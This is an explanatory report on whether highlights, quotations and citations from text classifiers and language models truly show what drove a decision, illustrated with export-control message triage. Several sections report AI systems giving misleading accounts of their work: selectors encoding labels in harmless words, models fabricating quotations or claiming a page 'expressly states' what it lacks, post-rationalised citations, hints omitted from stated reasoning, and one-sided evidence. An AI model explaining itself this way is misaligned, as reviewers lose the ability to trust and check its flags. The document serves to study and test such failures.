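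A reviewer who sees a passage depends on how well the model judges passages, and the results for passages are much weaker. The news model's macro-F1 was 0.39 on individual articles, against 0.87 on sources, although Cadigan and colleagues write that it classifies individual articles accurately. Its average error on articles was 0.69 on a three-point scale from left to right. Always guessing the centre would give 0.67 if the three classes were equally common. On passages from the stories, accuracy averaged 71% over seven kinds of warning, slightly below the 75% of Mixtral 8x7B, a general language model.

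The "performance and explanatory guarantees" in the paper's title are narrower than they sound. The performance guarantee seems to be that memory use need not grow with the length of the document, and it does not cover accuracy. Computing time does grow, to nearly 100 seconds for one training step on a million tokens. The explanatory guarantee is that the selected passages have the highest scores and therefore contribute most to the decision. In the main version this follows from simple arithmetic, because removing any other passage leaves every score unchanged.

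The guarantee applies to whole passages, not to the words inside them, so the reviewer still has about 200 words to search. For a finer highlight, Cadigan and colleagues used integrated gradients, which assigned most of the credit to "fossil fuel industry" in one passage from a left-leaning source. These word scores explain why the selector chose the passage, not the final classification, and they have the usual weaknesses of integrated gradients. The guarantee also does not mean that removing the passage shown would cancel the flag. If two passages score 0.90 and 0.88 and the threshold is 0.80, the document would still be flagged without the first.

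Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely in long documents, because they have more passages that could trigger one. If each passage had a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, independently of the others, a document with 500 passages would have a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged. Training on whole documents should lower the scores to compensate, but an agency should still check precision separately for long and short items.

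### Learning from evidence that people marked

People can also teach a system what to highlight by marking evidence in some of the training documents. Pruthi and colleagues combined 25,000 labelled film reviews with about 1,200 in which people had marked the evidence. Their system classifies the full review first and then extracts the evidence for that class. Its highlights matched the human markings with an F1 score of 0.46, against 0.28 for an attention-based method that used no marked evidence. About 100 marked reviews were enough to produce a benefit. With fewer, training the classifier's attention weights directly on the markings worked better.

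This design also lets a reviewer ask for evidence for each possible answer. For the pumps message, the system could show "Change the papers" as evidence of evasion and "farm equipment" as evidence of ordinary business. Pruthi and colleagues offer the output as a way to check the answer, not as an explanation of the classifier. They point out that the word "horror" may help a model predict a bad review, because horror films tend to get lower ratings, but no expert would mark the word as a reason.

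Training on marked evidence may do little for accuracy. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied passages that specialists had marked in cancer pathology reports to justify the site of the tumour. They added most of the 99,125 passages as extra training examples to 87,252 full reports. The accuracy of their better model rose from 90.0% to 90.4%, but adding the same number of full reports instead raised it to 90.8%. With only a few hundred passages for each of ten common cancers, overall performance generally fell. Training on the passages made the model's attention overlap slightly more with the specialists' markings, but extra reports had a similar effect on one of the two attention mechanisms.

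Metzner and colleagues also trained the better model on reports with the marked passages removed. It still reached 90.0%, the same as with full reports, while a model trained only on the marked passages reached 78.0%. The passages averaged about 14 words, or 4% of a report, and a pathology report probably repeats the diagnosis in several forms. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that a classifier needs the words an expert would point to.

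Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, had better results with disaster tweets. They trained a selector on words that three annotators had marked as justifying each label, such as "100,000 homes without power" for infrastructure damage. The system selects words and parts of the attached image, and a second classifier labels the tweet from that selection alone. Its macro-F1 was 0.822, against 0.834 for the best opaque model, and the selected words agreed closely with the human markings. However, when ten people saw only the selected words from each of 20 tweets, they identified the right class about 62% of the time. This doesn't prove that the highlights were poor, because the classes overlap and there was no comparison group with full tweets, but the second classifier may also have been using something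 that people didn't see in the selected words.

### How a selector can signal the answer

The predictor knows nothing about the message except what the selector passes on, but the choice of words can itself carry information. In this invented example, the selector has learned to keep one harmless word for evasion and another for ordinary business:

| Full message | Word shown | Predictor's score |
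|---|---|---|
| The pumps ship Friday. Change the papers to say farm equipment. | "Friday" | 0.95 |
| The pumps ship Friday. The invoice is attached. | "pumps" | 0.05 |

Both words occur in both messages, so neither is evidence of anything. The selector has classified the messages, and the predictor has learned which word stands for which class. The highlight would pass a sufficiency test perfectly, because the predictor's score depends only on the word shown. The penalty for length encourages this, since a one-word code incurs about the smallest penalty a selection can.

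In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. L2X, a method that trains the selector and predictor together, identified the digit 96.0% of the time from a single pixel. They then trained a separate predictor on images with random pixels hidden, so that it could not learn the selector's code. Given the same single pixels, this predictor was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

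The evidence from text is less dramatic. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, they were right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54% for a design that trains the selector and predictor separately. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions. Nguyen and colleagues' system could also pass information through the positions, because it keeps them intact by replacing each hidden word with an asterisk, and it trains the selector to predict the label as well as the evidence.

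A predictor can also learn meaningless patterns without any deliberate code. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one on a random 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor had learned chance patterns in the training data and did poorly on new reviews. In joint training, the selector can learn from such a predictor's feedback and select more of the same patterns. In one hand-picked example from the paper, the selector chose only a full stop as evidence for a positive review.

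A reviewer can at least notice an odd highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a harder case, in which the selector decides on one basis and shows another. Suppose it relies on the mail server, but keeps "Change the papers" whenever a message from that server contains the phrase. The phrase then nearly always appears with evasion in the predictor's training data, even if clerks elsewhere use it innocently every day. The reviewer sees convincing evidence and no sign that the selector relied on the server.

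Metadata is especially easy to lose in this way. Jethani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, joint training favours leaving out a feature that only determines which other features matter. If the destination country determines whether the price or the product name is relevant, the selector can show only the relevant one, and the predictor can infer the kind of country from that choice. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) tested this on artificial data in which one such feature was always important. L2X identified it in about 58% of cases and INVASE, another jointly trained method, in about 51%.

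### Remedies and what they cost

Jethani and colleagues' own remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on inputs with random features hidden, so it never learns from the selector's choices. These are the results on the digits, where a model with access to the whole image was right 97.8% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
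| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X therefore lost four percentage points of accuracy. Part of the loss came from the researchers' choice to use the fewest pixels that kept each method within 5% of the full model. An agency could run the same check on a vendor's tool by training its own predictor on messages with random words hidden, then testing it on the tool's highlights. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the tool's selector is signalling.

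REAL-X is limited because its predictor must handle any combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature added. Ellinson and colleagues instead train both networks together but replace hidden values with random ones from the rest of the data, so that gaps no longer stand out. In the artificial test, their method typically identified the important feature every time. On real credit-card data, it ranked customers by risk of default about as well as INVASE and slightly better than REAL-X. Their proof that signalling is impossible assumes that the replacements fit the values left visible, but the working version draws each replacement independently. They tested the method on tables and images but not on text, where independent draws would fill the gaps with unrelated words.

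For text, Liu and colleagues add a third network, an attacker, that searches each message for words that push the predictor towards the wrong class, and they train the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. They report better results than other recent select-then-predict methods on six text datasets. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists earlier remedies, including a second predictor that works from the unselected words and a single encoder shared by the selector and predictor.

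None of these remedies fully prevents selective quotation. Even if the predictor interprets every phrase correctly, giving "Change the papers" a high score and "farm equipment" a low one, a selector that has already used the mail server to classify the message can show whichever phrase supports that classification. The main version of MIL-BERT is safer in this respect because it scores each passage from that passage's text alone and uses the same score to select and to classify. However, this means it cannot combine evidence from different passages.

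Jacovi and Goldberg propose letting the classifier use the whole message. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor classifies the full message, the selector looks for words that support the result, and the software checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. This does not reduce accuracy, because the original decision stands. The reviewer sees some words that would have been enough for the flag, though the classifier also had the rest of the message when it decided.

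## When a language model does the triage, what do its quotations show?

A large language model can classify a message, explain the classification and quote evidence for it in a single response. The agency writes its criteria in ordinary language, such as "someone is trying to send restricted goods abroad without a licence", and gives them to the model with the message. For the pumps message, the model might return the label "relevant", the reason "the sender wants the shipping papers to describe the goods as farm equipment", and the quotation "Change the papers to say farm equipment".

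This design needs no labelled training examples, and an analyst can change the criteria by editing a sentence. The model can also combine evidence from distant parts of a document, which the main version of MIL-BERT cannot do. But the model generates its quotation like any other text, so nothing guarantees that the quoted words produced the label. Attribution scores differ because software calculates them from the classifier itself.

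### Four questions about a quotation

A quotation raises four separate questions. Software can help with all of them, but only the first has a simple and reliable check.

| Question | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it verbatim? | Search for the string in the message | Cutting a sentence short can change its meaning |
| Does it support the stated reason? | Entailment check, in which a second model judges whether one text implies another | The second model makes mistakes |
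| Does it support the label? | Entailment check against the written criteria | The rest of the message may change the meaning |
| Did it cause the label? | Delete the passage and run the model again | An unchanged label has several possible explanations |

The second and third questions can have different answers. "The pumps ship Friday" fully supports the reason "the sender expects a shipment on Friday", but that reason does little to justify flagging the message, because honest exporters also ship goods on Fridays.

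A quotation can also pass the first three checks and fail the fourth. Suppose the sender's domain belongs to a company that newspapers have accused of export offences, and the model's training data included those articles. An agency might get these results:

| Text given to the model | Label | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Full message and sender's domain | Relevant | "Change the papers to say farm equipment" |
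| Same, without the quoted sentence | Relevant | "The pumps ship Friday" |
| Full message, without the domain | Not relevant | None |

The first quotation is exact and supports both the reason and the label. But the model gives the same label when that sentence is removed, and a different label when only the domain is removed. The flag depended on the company's reputation, and the reviewer would see no sign of this.

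### Exact words, partial support

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models on the first two questions. They gave each model sections of medical guidelines and 222 clinical questions, and told it to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Their software accepted an exact match, a match that differed only in case, symbols or formatting, or a match with an ellipsis in the middle. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim. These are the results for six of the models:

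| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

In most of the larger models' failures, the quotations supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of 97.7% of its claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the model had usually quoted too little from a source that contained the evidence. The same would happen with the pumps message if the stated reason mentioned industrial pumps and the quotation covered only the papers. A second search, for a quotation to support each part of the reason, seems an easy improvement.

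Some models also misquote their sources. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 42% for Mistral Small 4. It paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts and fabricated all or part of more than 14%.

Ordinary software should do the matching, because a language model may report a match that doesn't exist. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed the page numbers in legal citations and asked GPT-5 whether the cited page supported the point. GPT-5 wrongly accepted some of the altered citations, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not on it.

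The software should also search only the message, not the whole prompt. In one run reported in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text classification, 76% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasons referred to the worked example in the prompt instead of the text it was classifying. The researchers attributed this to the prompt's formatting. The three other models did not make this mistake. Even an exact match from the right message can mislead, because "Change the papers" occurs word for word in "Do not change the papers". The display should therefore show the quotation within the message.

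There is less evidence on the third question. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to find passages in scientific papers that supported or contradicted a claim. A doctoral student checked 113 of the excerpts and agreed with the model on 73.5% of the supporting ones. Nearly all the others were relevant to the claim but gave no specific evidence for it. The check had one judge and covered two claims, but a model doing triage could easily make the same error, such as offering any sentence about pumps as evidence of evasion.

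### Citations chosen after the answer

Most research on the fourth question studies systems that retrieve passages, answer a factual question and cite the passages. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They contrast this with post-rationalization, in which a model produces an answer from what it learned in training and then cites a passage that happens to agree. Some systems write the whole answer before looking for sources, and Wallat and colleagues regard their citations as unfaithful by design, even when they are correct.

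To test for post-rationalization, researchers took a short phrase, usually two to four tokens long, from a model's answer, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The model was Command R+, which its maker had trained to give cited answers. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

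Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They counted every case and added a control run without the planted words. The citation moved to the altered passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set of web texts. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

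Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been obeying an instruction to answer from the passages, since one of them now contained the words. That explanation is reasonable when the planted words state the fact in question, but "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, regardless of the citations. None post-rationalized measurably less, and one did so slightly more on the web texts.

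Changing a fact in the source is a more direct test. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model should give the new value if it used the passages and the old one if it relied on its training. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from training. The rate depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from training still had a citation.

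An entailment check did not detect the claims that came from training. Abbas and colleagues paired these with claims based on the passages, and for Qwen2.5-7B the checker scored the claim based on the passages higher 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was despite the fact that the passages cited for the claims from training never contained the date claimed. The checker was a small specialised model, and a current large model might detect such a plain contradiction. In ordinary use, though, the passage and the training data often agree, so there is no contradiction to detect.

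These experiments may overstate the problem for triage, because a private message is unlikely to be in the training data for the model to recall. But the model can still rely on what it has learned about a company, a town or a dialect. An agency could adapt Abbas and colleagues' test by replacing the sender's domain with an invented one, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the label changes.

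Evidence on larger recent models is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mostly from their training when given noisy retrieved passages. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for citation faithfulness, against 0.758 for a system built to correct its citations. But that score measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so it only suggests where the answer came from. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers gave models hints. The models, including those trained to reason at length, often left the hints out of their stated reasoning even when the hints had clearly changed their answers.

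### Tracing an answer by deletion

Leave-one-out removal also works on language models, usually with whole sentences or documents instead of words, but it still needs a separate run for each one removed. *AttriBoT* (2024) and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) approximate it with less computation. *ContextCite* resembles LIME. It deletes random selections of sentences, records each time the probability p that the model would still generate its original statement, and fits a linear formula to log(p / (1 − p)). A penalty sets most of the sentences' weights to zero, which reduces the number of runs needed because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The weights identify sentences that led to a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence, deletion can find that sentence,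 while a search for supporting text might find nothing.

For triage, the software should measure the probability of the label alone. Deleting a quoted sentence will almost always make the model less likely to copy it, whether or not the sentence affected the label. ContextCite calculates the probability of a statement given everything the model has already written, so if the quotation comes before the label, the deleted sentence is still in the response. The software can avoid this by having the model give the label first, or by generating a new response after each deletion.

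Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the existing shortcuts have no accuracy guarantee for modern models and can fail when passages interact. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within a chosen error, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the text. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The guarantee assumes that the effects of complicated interactions between deletions fade quickly. They found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it would not work on a vendor's closed product.

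Removing documents to see which ones affect a model's output can give very different results from the model's own citations. In one case from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that two film-makers had the same nationality and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations.

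A low deletion score is hard to interpret, however. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared attribution scores before and after training. Many supporting passages got lower scores once the model had learned their content, because it could answer without them. The researchers also tested whether scores from four attribution methods could distinguish passages the model had trained on from new ones. The best result was 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

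If deleting the quoted sentence changes the label, the agency has good evidence that the label depended on it. If the label stays the same, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or another sentence or something the model learned in training may have been enough to produce the label without it. In the pumps example, the further test of deleting the domain resolved this.

### The sentence that would clear the sender

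Suppose the pumps message continues: "The old form calls them mining pumps, but these are the irrigation units." The model again quotes only "Change the papers to say farm equipment". The quotation is exact, supports the reason, supports the label when read alone, and may well have caused the label. It passes all four checks but still misleads the reviewer, because it leaves out the next sentence, which probably clears the sender. When there are eleven false flags for every true one, as in the earlier example, a sentence that clears the sender may be the most useful one to highlight.

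Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, provides some evidence of one-sidedness. He asked DeepSeek-R1 to label texts from three datasets and explain each label. He also trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks and used them to find the five words in each text that most supported the classifier's label and the five that most contradicted it. On news articles, with one of these classifiers, DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned these shares of the words:

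| DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 15% |
| Wrong | 47% | 25% |

Patil calls the difference between the two rows support-contra asymmetry, and suggests that explanations of wrong labels refer to misleading words more often. But he defines "contradicting" relative to the linear classifier's label. When that classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, a contradicting word may favour DeepSeek-R1's answer, so explanations of wrong labels could be just as one-sided as explanations of correct ones.

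Patil also deleted the contradicting words and ran DeepSeek-R1 again. Its accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 85.4% when he deleted random words. The contradicting words therefore affected the model's labels, although its explanations seldom mentioned them. He chose the words using a different classifier, so the study cannot show whether any single explanation was faithful.

The obvious remedy is to ask the model for passages that count against the label as well as for it. Kambhamettu and colleagues' system does this, and the student judge agreed with GPT-5.1 on every excerpt it had classified as contradicting. This shows that the contrary passages it returned were good, but not how many it missed. The researchers also told the model to leave out weak or ambiguous evidence, which would be a bad instruction for triage, where even a hint of an innocent explanation may be worth reviewing.

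Kambhamettu and colleagues then asked 15 people to rewrite a claim to fit the evidence, once with this system and once with a chatbot that answered questions about the papers. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave claims rewritten with the system an average of 4.00 and claims rewritten with the chatbot an average of 2.87. Eight people included evidence on both sides in a rewritten claim, six of them while using the system. The two tools differed in several other ways, so the contrary passages may account for only part of the improvement.

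Another approach is to require the model to give a verdict on every passage, so that it cannot ignore one. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to classify each retrieved document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, and identify any conflict among them before answering. This training made the models much better at refusing to answer when the documents were inadequate. Their F1 score for refusals was at least 0.826, while no untrained model scored above 0.429. Training on final answers alone helped less. The paper did not test whether models leave out contrary evidence, but the same format could make a triage model assess the sentence about irrigation units.

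Deleting sentences can also reveal some omissions. If removing an unquoted sentence makes the label "relevant" more likely, that sentence counted against the flag and the display should show it. This test can't find sentences the model ignored, because removing them changes nothing. A reviewer who sees an empty list of contrary passages also can't tell whether the message contained none or the model missed them. An agency could estimate how often the model misses such passages by adding sentences that count against the flag to messages it has already reviewed, then counting how many the model lists.

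## Do highlights reflect what the model actually used?

A reviewer cannot tell by looking at a highlight whether the classifier relied on it. Researchers usually test this by deleting either the highlighted text or the rest of the message, then running the classifier again.

### Two measures of faithfulness

If f(x) is the classifier's score for a message x, and r is the highlighted part of it, then

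comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the score depended on the highlight. Low sufficiency means the highlight alone would have produced almost the same score, so a lower figure is better.

In the linear model for the pumps message, removing "change the papers" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45, so the comprehensiveness is 0.45. Keeping only that phrase gives a sum of −3.0 + 2.4 = −0.6 and a score of 0.35, so the sufficiency is 0.55. The phrase had a large effect, but other features carried much of the flag. The table compares it with longer highlights:

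| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "change the papers" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "change the papers" and "pumps" | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| The whole text | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| "change the papers", "pumps" and the sender's domain | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Even the whole text has a sufficiency of 0.23, because it does not include the sender's domain. If the test had deleted only words and kept the domain, the whole text would have had a perfect sufficiency of 0. A vendor's figures therefore mean little unless the vendor also says how the test handled metadata.

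Longer highlights tend to do better on both measures, so a fair comparison uses highlights of the same length. The possible fall in the score also varies between messages. An empty message would score 0.05 in this model, so the largest expected fall is 0.85. Some researchers normalise the measures by dividing by this figure. Removing "change the papers" then causes 53% of the possible fall, and keeping only that phrase recovers 36% of it.

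These measures became standard through *ERASER*, which adapted them from earlier work. For methods that score every word, the benchmark deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the results. It also reports how well the scores match the evidence that people marked. These are its results for one classifier on film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with people (1 is perfect) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
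|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's highlights agreed best with people's, but deleting the words attention ranked highest affected the classifier less than deleting the words LIME ranked highest. An agency that chose a method by asking analysts which highlights looked best might well have chosen attention. In two of the seven datasets, however, LIME came first on both agreement with people and comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the highlighted words affects the classifier.

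### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against treating attention weights as explanations. They mainly studied classifiers built on LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes the words of a text in sequence. They first compared how attention ranked the words with how gradients and leave-one-out removal ranked them, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out removal. On one class of newsgroup posts about sport, it was only 0.07 and 0.06. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the LSTM mixes information between neighbouring words.

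Next, "Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and left everything else alone. It shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the classifier had put a large weight on "waste". The search moved that weight to words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. A heatmap of the new weights would have highlighted different words for the same prediction. One exception was the hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words reliably indicate the diagnosis.

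Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A classifier computes its attention weights from parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. The average film review in the data has 179 words, and there are many ways to weight 179 numbers and get the same total.

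"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention explains a classifier's decisions. One retrains the classifiers with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 scores only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention contributed almost nothing there, so these datasets cannot show whether it explains the decisions. Another test trains the same classifier from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary. They varied a lot on summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights on those summaries less surprising.

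For the third test, they trained a complete adversarial model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
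| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model's attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights carried information about which words matter, and on these two tasks the adversarial weights carried much less. On a third task, classifying types of anaemia, the adversarial weights worked just as well as the originals. The test is limited as a check on highlights because it shows that the weights are higher on words useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words for a particular prediction.

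Later work has mostly settled the practical question. Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance until the decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone. Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist. Their point seems right for a triage display, where raw attention weights provide a first guess that takes little compute, but an agency that wants to know what caused a flag should use a method designed to measure importance. The theoretical question is less settled. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied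 mainly on experiments, and cites 2022 work that found the answer depends heavily on the task.

### The trouble with deleting words

Most of this evidence depends on deleting words, which can leave a text unlike anything in the training data. Without "Change the papers", the second sentence of the pumps message becomes "to say farm equipment". A linear model drops one number from its sum, but a neural network trained on whole sentences may respond unpredictably to the fragment. Its score might therefore fall because the sentence is broken rather than because evidence is missing.

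In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trace this argument to Hooker and colleagues but think it needs strengthening. If a particular trained model changes its output when a word is deleted, the deletion certainly caused the change. But they think the size of the change may depend on chance factors in training rather than on anything the model learned.

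Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test measures each word's importance as the drop in score when a placeholder, called a mask, replaces it. If "brilliant" scores 0.95, its importance is 0.05 when the mask scores 0.90, but 0.75 when the mask scores 0.20. The mask never occurred in training, so its score depends largely on the network's design and random starting values.

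One reply, also from Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the highlighted words from the training texts too and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls sharply, the words mattered. But this tests a highlighting method over a whole dataset, not a single flag, and the retrained classifier may learn to use other words. In the cancer study by Metzner and colleagues, models trained on reports without the marked passages did better than models trained on the passages alone, so the rest of the text held plenty of useful information. A classifier trained on the full reports may still rely on the marked passages.

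Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as full ones. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made the classifiers much more robust to deletions and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. An agency that trains its own classifier could probably accept that loss, but it can't retrain a vendor's closed product. Any tests after retraining would also apply to the new classifier, not the one that produced last year's flags.

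In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a language model's initial training. Their company, Guide Labs, builds models of this kind, so it has an interest in the argument. Its Steerling-8B model learns by filling in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input. They report that it scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also point out that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input, which better deletion tests cannot fix. A highlight that is faithful to one classifier may therefore be wrong about its replacement, even if both flag the message.

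Deletion tests remain in use despite the objection. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses one to judge methods for tracing a language model's answers. The test deletes sentences from the prompt, starting with those ranked most important, and measures the probability of the answer. It replaces each deleted sentence with markers that normally signal the end of a text, and a row of these in the middle of a prompt is presumably unfamiliar to the model too.

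A method can also do well on the tests because it searched for highlights that score well on them. Hase and colleagues compared several methods with random search, which tries highlights at random and keeps the one that scores best. With the same amount of computation, neither LIME nor integrated gradients consistently beat random search. Only their own search algorithm did, and it looks directly for highlights with good sufficiency or comprehensiveness. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that highlights reflect what the model used when the highlighting method has optimised the same measure.

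### Planting a known cause

Researchers would have less need for the deletion tests if they knew what the classifier had used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) arranged this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by copying some of the texts in a dataset, inserting made-up words into the copies, and setting each copy's label according to those words. They then trained a classifier on the original texts and the copies together.

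They also checked that the classifier had learned to use the planted words. On test texts whose labels depended only on those words, it was right at least 99.7% of the time, while a classifier trained on the original data was right 50% of the time. Nothing else in the texts could have indicated the label, so a faithful method should rank the planted words highest.

There were three kinds of shortcut: a single word that determined the label, a word that did so only if another special word was present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label. The tables below give the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top on long film reviews. The first is for BERT:

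| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The results for an LSTM were quite different:

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
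|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The gradient-size method scores each word by the size of its gradient and ignores the direction, so it can't show whether the word counted for or against the flag. It was the best method for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it for that reason, but for the LSTM it missed about half of the planted words in the two harder tests. Integrated gradients did poorly on BERT with the zero baseline that its inventors recommend for text. LIME was never the worst, but it missed more than a quarter of the words in the ordered pairs on BERT.

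A method that works on one classifier may therefore fail on another, and a good result with single words is weak evidence that the method will work on combinations. An agency could run this test on its own system. It could add an invented mail server to copies of some training messages, label those copies as evasion, retrain the classifier, and check whether the tool marks the server, which a tool that scores only words would fail to do.

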